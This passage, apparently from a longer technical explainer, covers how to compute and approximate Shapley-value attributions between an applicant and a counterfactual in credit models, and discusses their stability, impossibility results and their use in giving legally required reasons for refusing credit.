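The guarantee covers the worst case, and most models are far from it. If no change lowers the score, as in the loan example, every credit lies between 0 and 0.60 and about 6,600 orders are enough. The number is smaller still when calculated from the actual spread of the credits. Income's six possible credits have a standard deviation of 0.151, so about 880 orders would bring the usual 95% margin of error down to 0.01. In practice, it makes sense to calculate this margin from the sampled credits and keep sampling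 until it is small enough.

Exact calculation is the better choice for a game as small as the loan example. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) shows this for a game with seven players, each a source of data on materials. It compares sampled shares with the exact shares calculated from the values of all 128 coalitions. With 3,000 sampled orders, the largest error among the seven shares was typically 0.000857 in the game's units. Two of the players had exactly equal shares, but sampling will nearly always put one of them slightly ahead, even with more orders.

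The paper also describes a shortcut that stops evaluating an order once the score is close enough to the final one and gives the remaining players zero. This is risky with counterfactuals because the score can reach f(c) halfway through an order, fall with the next change and recover with the last. The shortcut would give both of those changes zero.

### An order and its reverse

A better way to save evaluations is to follow each random order with its reverse. In the loan example, income's credit ranges from 0.20 to 0.55 over single orders. Averaged over an order and its reverse, it ranges only from 0.325 to 0.375:

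| Order and its reverse | Income | Debt | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, account age | 0.375 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| Income, account age, debt | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Debt, income, account age | 0.325 | 0.200 | 0.075 |
| Exact share | 0.358 | 0.183 | 0.058 |

For the same margin of 0.01, about 22 such pairs, or 44 orders, replace the 880 independent ones.

Reversing an order switches which of any two features comes first. Each feature therefore gets the pair's dividend once across the two orders, which averages to the equal split that the Shapley value requires. Mayer and Wüthrich prove in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (2025) that this kind of sampling is exact if no interaction involves more than two features. A single order and its reverse are then enough, which for the 109 pixels would take 218 scores, including the two endpoints. Only interactions among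 three or more features, such as the three-way dividend of 0.10 in the loan example, cause any error.

### KernelSHAP's regression

Each score in a sampled order helps to estimate only two shares, those of the features that change just before and just after it. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses every score for all the shares at once. It looks for the K numbers whose sums best predict the values of the coalitions:

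$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\varnothing\ne S\ne N}\frac{1}{\binom{K}{|S|}\,|S|\,(K-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

The shares must also add up to v(N) − v(∅). If the sum covers every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

With three features, one can check this by hand, because all six coalitions in the sum have the same weight. Without the condition on the total, the best fit for the loan example is 0.275 for income, 0.100 for debt and −0.025 for account age. These add up to 0.35, which is 0.25 less than the required total. Imposing the condition adds a third of the shortfall to each feature, which gives the exact shares: 0.358, 0.183 and 0.058.

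For larger K, KernelSHAP fits the same equation to a sample of coalitions. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two common refinements. Paired sampling adds the complement of every sampled coalition, so each feature is switched on in exactly half of the sample. Sampling without replacement avoids evaluating the same coalition twice, and the SHAP package scores all coalitions of a given size when the limit on evaluations allows.

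Musco and Witter propose a different way to choose which coalitions to sample. KernelSHAP picks coalitions in proportion to their weight in the equation, so it samples very small and very large ones more often. With ten changes, 39% of its samples contain one or nine changes and only 7% contain five. Musco and Witter use leverage scores, which measure how much a regression depends on each data point. Sampling by leverage score here means choosing a size from 1 to K − 1 with equal probability, then choosing a random coalition of that size. With ten changes, each size gets 11% of the samples.

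The Leverage SHAP method needs a number of evaluations that grows slightly faster than K, roughly as K log K. Its average error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP package. Its theoretical guarantee only limits how much worse the fit can be than the best possible additive fit. If the changes interact strongly, even the best additive fit is poor, and the guarantee allows a larger error in the shares.

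One remedy is to fit the interactions as well. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add terms for groups of features to the regression, then split each group's coefficient equally among its members. This made the estimates more accurate in their tests. They also prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same shares as their method with all pairs included, without fitting the pairs. With 100 changes, this avoids fitting 4,950 terms. Including all groups of three would add another 161,700, so users with many changes would have to select a few of these groups.

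Neither sampling orders nor regression is always better. Mayer and Wüthrich find that sampling orders gives smaller errors for the same number of samples, but one order takes many more evaluations than one coalition, so regression may be more accurate for the same number of evaluations. If the model is a sum of separate parts, complicated interactions in one part don't affect the estimates from sampled orders for features in other parts, but they can affect the regression estimates. The four most accurate methods in a 2025 benchmark cited by Fumagalli and colleagues are sampled orders, KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, and a method that fits a tree model to the sampled scores and corrects for its errors.

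Sampling works even for the models listed as hard in the complexity table because it limits the absolute error. In the 3-SAT construction, the extra feature's share may be positive but far too small to detect with a sample of any reasonable size. Reporting it as roughly zero is accurate to two decimal places but doesn't solve the 3-SAT problem. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small error relative to the size of the share is NP-hard. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) provides provable bounds on the exact values.

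### Choosing a method for 5, 15 and 100 changes

Suppose a lender has one factual, one counterfactual and a model it can only query.

| Method | 5 changes | 15 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mixed inputs | 32 | 32,768 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 orders and their reverses | 802 | 2,802 | 19,802 |
| 500 orders and their reverses | 4,002 | 14,002 | 99,002 |

With five changes, the lender should score all 32 inputs, because sampling just four random orders and their reverses would require scoring about as many and would only approximate the Shapley values.

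With 15 changes, the choice between exact and approximate calculation depends on how fast the model runs. At 10,000 scores per second, the exact calculation takes about three seconds, so there is no reason to approximate. If each score takes a second, the exact calculation takes nine hours, while an approximation using 100 orders and their reverses takes 2,800 evaluations, or about 47 minutes. The lender can then check the margins of error and add more orders if two important features are too close to rank. Leverage SHAP with the same number of evaluations is a reasonable alternative.

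With 100 changes, an exact calculation is possible only if the lender has access to the model's internal structure. For a sum of trees, TreeSHAP gives the exact shares when the factual is its only background row. For any other model, the lender can approximate the shares by sampling 500 orders and their reverses, which takes about ten seconds at 10,000 scores per second. If the changes are pixels, the user can also group them into ten regions and score all 1,024 combinations. This gives exact shares for the regions but none for the individual pixels.

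## How stable the attributions are and whether they help people

Even exact Shapley values can leave an applicant unsure what to do. Albini and colleagues claim that CF-SHAP, which uses each person's counterfactuals as SHAP's references, gives better guidance on what to change than SHAP with other references. They tested this on simulated applicants.

### The CF-SHAP benchmark

Albini and colleagues used two lending datasets, HELOC and Lending Club, and a wine-quality dataset. For each, they trained a boosted-tree model and explained up to 4,000 cases that had received the unfavourable decision. Only Lending Club could have reached that limit, because the full test sets for HELOC and wine contain 2,962 and 1,470 inputs. The references for each case were its 100 nearest counterfactuals.

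The simulated applicant changes only the k features that count most against her, moving each in the direction of its derived trend, towards its average value in the counterfactuals. She changes them together, in fixed proportions, until the model's decision switches. The proportions are random in the main version, because real applicants differ in what they find easy to change, and match the Shapley values in another.

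The length of her route is the total distance that her features move before the model approves her, measured in percentiles of the training data. Suppose the top two features are income and debt, and she moves income twice as far as debt. If the model approves her once her income has risen by 20 percentile points and debt has fallen by 10, the distance is 0.30. If no point along the route leads to approval, the distance is set to infinity. The researchers call the negative of this distance the explanation's "counterfactual-ability".

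They then took the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP led to an easier route than another method and subtracted the percentage in which it led to a harder one. The table shows the result against the strongest alternative, SHAP with references drawn from all training inputs that received the other decision.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals per case | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | 5 features |
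|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 100 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| HELOC | 10 | −1.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| HELOC | 1 | −8.6 | −6.4 | −18.1 | −26.7 | −31.7 |
| Lending Club | 100 | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Lending Club | 10 | −14.0 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 21.6 |
| Lending Club | 1 | −28.0 | −13.8 | −5.0 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Wine | 100 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |
| Wine | 10 | 9.6 | 19.0 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 19.1 |
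| Wine | 1 | −0.4 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

The paper reports that CF-SHAP outperforms the other methods on all three datasets. With 100 counterfactuals, it does so in 13 of the 15 comparisons in the table. The two exceptions are on the lending datasets when the applicant changes only one feature, where CF-SHAP was slightly worse than a competing method at picking the most useful feature to change.

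Most of the wins are modest. If there were no ties, the 17.1 for Lending Club would mean that CF-SHAP's route was easier in about 59% of cases and harder in 41%. The score doesn't measure how much easier or harder each route was.

The rows with one counterfactual matter most for CounterShapley, which also uses only one. On HELOC with five features, the shares computed from one counterfactual led to the harder route in about two-thirds of cases. Albini and colleagues attribute this to one point describing the decision boundary poorly. The simulated applicant also changes her features in random proportions, which usually takes her away from the counterfactual. She never uses the counterfactual itself, although copying all its values would guarantee approval.

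The benchmark tests the shares and the directions together, so it doesn't separate their effects. CF-SHAP's directions were specific to each applicant, while those of the competing methods came from the correlation between each feature and the outcome across the whole training set. With more neighbours, CF-SHAP's references become more like a competing method's, so the gap between the two should eventually close. On the wine data with five features, however, the result fell from −18.9 with 500 neighbours to −37.0 with 1,000, and the directions may well be the reason.

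Albini and colleagues also checked whether the routes led to realistic inputs by measuring the average distance from the end of each route to its five nearest neighbours. CF-SHAP did better than the other methods on all three datasets. The conclusions changed little under other rules for the applicant's behaviour or the cost.

### What simulated applicants leave open

No real people took part in the benchmark. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that predicting how people will use an explanation is very hard and suggest basing future versions of the rules on psychological research. A real applicant may not know what a percentile point of debt means in dollars, and may well try to improve a feature that already counts in her favour.

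The benchmark also doesn't compare the shares with simply giving the applicant a counterfactual. An applicant who could consider every possible change would choose the counterfactual that takes the least effort, and by definition no route based on the shares can take less. The shares would have to help in some other way, perhaps by letting her adapt the plan when one of the changes turns out to be impossible. Only a study with real applicants could show whether they do. Belahcen and Mussard's experiments can't show this either, since they compare rankings and model outputs.

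Showing people only the top few features may also work less well for models with more features. Mothilal and colleagues report that the more features a dataset has, the less often the top-ranked ones can change or preserve a decision by themselves.

### Search methods that disagree

The advice can depend on the search program, as the three counterfactuals for one German Credit applicant showed. Belahcen and Mussard required each program to raise her score from 0.144 to at least 0.8. Her checking account (X8) had the largest share with Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the input, and with a genetic algorithm. Another feature, X22, had the largest share with a search based on DiCE.

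The paper nevertheless describes the top contributor as stable and says that the methods never disagree about which feature matters most. Its own results contradict this. The Growing Spheres counterfactual changed four features, and X22 wasn't among them, so X22's share there must be zero. The example covers only one applicant, so it shows that the top feature can change but not how often.

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2023) studies the problem on a larger scale, with 12 search methods, 40 datasets and two black-box models. It warns that someone could make an unfair model look fair by choosing counterfactuals that hide sensitive features. Shapley values don't prevent this, because a sensitive feature that the chosen counterfactual leaves unchanged gets an attribution of zero.

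Results can vary much less within one program. When Mothilal and colleagues varied how strongly DiCE favours diverse counterfactuals, the feature importances based on its output correlated above 0.96 on all their datasets. But *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found DiCE's feature rankings less stable than those of SHAP and LIME, and close to random on one dataset. Both findings can hold because the first compares settings of one program and the second assesses how reliable each method's individual rankings are.

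### Repeated runs and nearby inputs

SHAP attributions can also vary when the person and the model stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* finds that this variation is widespread and persists even for high-confidence predictions. When an input and its counterfactual differ in only a few features, a lender can avoid the variation by keeping the counterfactual fixed and scoring every mixed input, since that calculation involves no randomness.

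Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, compare SHAP's explanation of an input with its explanations of nearby counterfactuals. They run DiCE with several random seeds, pool the counterfactuals, remove duplicates and keep the nearest ones. They measure how much each feature's share changes, using the same background and the model's log-odds throughout. They test logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of tree model on four datasets from fairness research, and compare stability between groups of people. They warn that small, realistic changes to an input can shift SHAP's attributions substantially.

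Some of this shift is unavoidable. Both explanations start from the same average score, so the changes in the shares must add up to f(c) − f(x). In a logistic regression, the change in each feature's share of the log-odds equals the share that CounterShapley would give it, so an auditor would be wrong to treat every such shift as a fault.

Shifts in the attributions of unchanged features are harder to interpret. Suppose a model returns x₁x₂ and the background contains only (0, 0). Each feature gets an attribution of 0.5 for the factual (1, 1) and 1.5 for the counterfactual (3, 1), so the attribution of x₂ triples although x₂ hasn't changed.

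| Feature | SHAP share at (1, 1) | SHAP share at (3, 1) | Shift | CounterShapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting one SHAP explanation from the other would split the rise equally between the two features, even though only x₁ changed. The direct comparison attributes the whole rise to x₁.

### What a share reveals about a further change

A feature's share of f(c) − f(x) covers the whole move from x to c. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using this share to infer the effect of a smaller change, or of going further in the same direction, can be no better than guessing.

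Their theorem applies to any method that satisfies completeness, which is another name for efficiency, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and CounterShapley satisfy both.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any number chosen as a feature's share, and any pattern in which the score responds to small changes in that feature, some model has both. They construct the model by fixing the pattern near the input and adjusting the model further away until the share equals the chosen number.

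In a hypothetical example, the counterfactual changes only an applicant's income, from £30,000 to £40,000. Her score rises from 0.20 to 0.60 under two different models, so income's Shapley value is 0.40 in both.

| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £32,000 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| £40,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £42,000 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

In model B, a raise of £2,000 lowers her score. If approval requires a score of 0.5, a raise of £12,000 is too large and she doesn't get the loan. She can't tell from the share which model she faces.

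The theorem puts this in the language of statistical tests. Suppose someone uses the share to decide between two patterns, such as a rising score and a falling one. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each pattern correctly, in the worst case over the possible models. For every rule for reading the share,

$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves equality, with 0.5 for both.

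The proof requires a feature that varies continuously, references that lie outside the small range in question, and a class of models flexible enough to change shape within that range, such as neural networks of reasonable size. When the counterfactual is the only reference, the theorem covers changes to the feature that are smaller than the counterfactual's change. Swapping the input and the counterfactual only reverses the signs of the attributions, so the theorem also covers small changes that start from the counterfactual.

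Linear models are an exception, because dividing one share by the size of the change gives the slope everywhere. If a lender constrains its model never to lower the score as income rises, the applicant also knows the right direction, but from the constraint rather than the share. The theorem doesn't make the counterfactual c any less reliable, because the model still approves it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also study average performance, using the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models whenever the references' average value of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. That range requires a further condition, such as references that average zero. For n = 2, the rate is about 31% if half the references are at −0.8 and half at 0.8, but about 2%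 if they are all at 0.8. In this example, the attribution is a much better guide to the slope's sign when it uses a reference close to the input than when it uses a spread of references.

The experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to predict whether raising a feature slightly would give a higher output than lowering it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments, while simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

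The prediction rule in that task was needlessly crude because it treated a large positive share as a reason to raise the feature, without checking whether the feature was above or below its reference value. In a linear model where more income always helps, a person with below-average income gets a negative share, so the rule would tend to suggest changing income in the wrong direction. Someone who can see the counterfactual knows which way income moved and can avoid this mistake. The theorem still holds because it covers every possible rule.

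Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For a model whose slope has a known limit, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations can show, with more than 90% sensitivity, whether small changes to ten features affect the output. If an applicant has a definite plan, the lender needs only one evaluation to get the score for her proposed income and debt.

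### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. The regulation's official interpretations describe several ways to select the reasons, including comparing the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score and comparing her with all applicants.

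This duty only requires the lender to explain the refusal, not to tell the applicant how to get approved. A share can therefore be a legitimate reason even if it is a poor guide to what she should do next. But the lender still has to decide whom to compare her with.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose Baseline Shapley for this purpose. The lender picks a reference point that the model would approve and divides the difference in the log-odds of default between the two. The researchers, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, list several possible references:

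- a point with very good values for every feature, which they describe as common practice
- a point at some percentile of each feature, such as the median
- the nearest point on the decision boundary, which is a counterfactual
- the nearest such point that changes only the features the applicant can most easily improve.

They see two problems with using the nearest counterfactual as the reference: the lender only estimates the boundary from data, and a reference that differs between applicants may be hard to explain to customers.

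The demonstration uses simulated credit card data, a neural network and a reference at the 75th percentile of each feature. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. The length of her credit history accounts for 59.5% of the difference in log-odds, and her three credit inquiries in the past 12 months account for 31.2%.

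The applicant is 3.24 in log-odds from the reference but only 0.22 from the threshold, so about 93% of the difference that the shares explain lies beyond the point at which the lender would have approved her. Her three inquiries have a share of 1.01, and the paper's plots suggest that their effect is close to linear, so one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval. Instead, she learns that her main problem is a short credit history, which only time can fix.

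The attributions also depend on the choice of players. For a second refused applicant, whose predicted probability is 85.8%, three overlapping measures of late payments get 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the difference, while credit history gets 26.5%. When Nair and colleagues treat the three measures as one player, late payments get 75.7% and clearly become the main reason.

They also argue that credit models should be monotone, so that a feature such as late payments can only count against the applicant. This would rule out the reversals in model B. They object to tree models because the prediction jumps at each split. Predictions for two almost identical applicants can differ by the full height of the jump, and a lender would struggle to justify that difference to the applicant it refuses.

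### How the reference changes the main reason

Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers, returned to the problem with Burakov in a simulation with realistic credit records. They take references from applicants who only just passed, so the total that the Shapley values divide stays close to the refused applicant's real shortfall. Each refused applicant is compared with 50 of these references. The lender can draw them at random or choose those that the tree model treats as most similar to the refused applicant.

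One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with the random group, her largest disadvantage was the delinquency. The similar group had delinquency records closer to hers but used only 27% of their revolving credit on average. Compared with them, her largest disadvantage was her use of revolving credit. The model and the passing score were the same in both comparisons. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that nothing in the Shapley formula favours either group.

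A lender's choice of reference can therefore change the main reason in the letter, remove a factor altogether or, as in the Wells Fargo example, add shortcomings that the applicant didn't need to fix. The choice doesn't affect the score or the decision.

Even with a fixed reference, the lender may not know how to word the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the credit limit, the balance and the percentage used as one player, since any two of them determine the third. If this group receives a large share, the lender can't tell from it whether to write that the balance is too high or the limit too low.

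### Assumptions behind the advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues more broadly that explanations highlighting a few features are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Fewer recent inquiries" may mean waiting, while "higher income" could mean a promotion, a second job or a move to another city. Another assumption is that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale. The CF-SHAP benchmark relies on this when it counts a change of ten percentile points in income as the same effort as a change of ten in debt.

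Such explanations also treat features as if they mattered only to the decision. An applicant who empties her savings to pay off a debt may improve her score but be unable to pay for a car repair a month later. The explanations also assume that the model is monotone, has only two outcomes and doesn't change over time. If the lender retrains its model while she is paying off the debt, the new model may refuse her anyway.

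The three researchers also warn that these explanations give decision makers unchecked power, because someone has to choose which features to highlight. Knowing more about the applicant's life would make the advice more useful, but they see a paradox in how such explanations try to respect her autonomy. Useful explanations are also in tension with the lender's wish to keep its model hidden. Counterfactuals appealed to Wachter and colleagues partly because they let the lender do so.

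Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations produced after the fact can't do what the law expects of them when the two sides have opposing interests. A refused applicant and the lender are often in this position. The lender chooses the model, the search program and the reference, and without access to the model the applicant can't check whether another reasonable choice would have given her a different reason.
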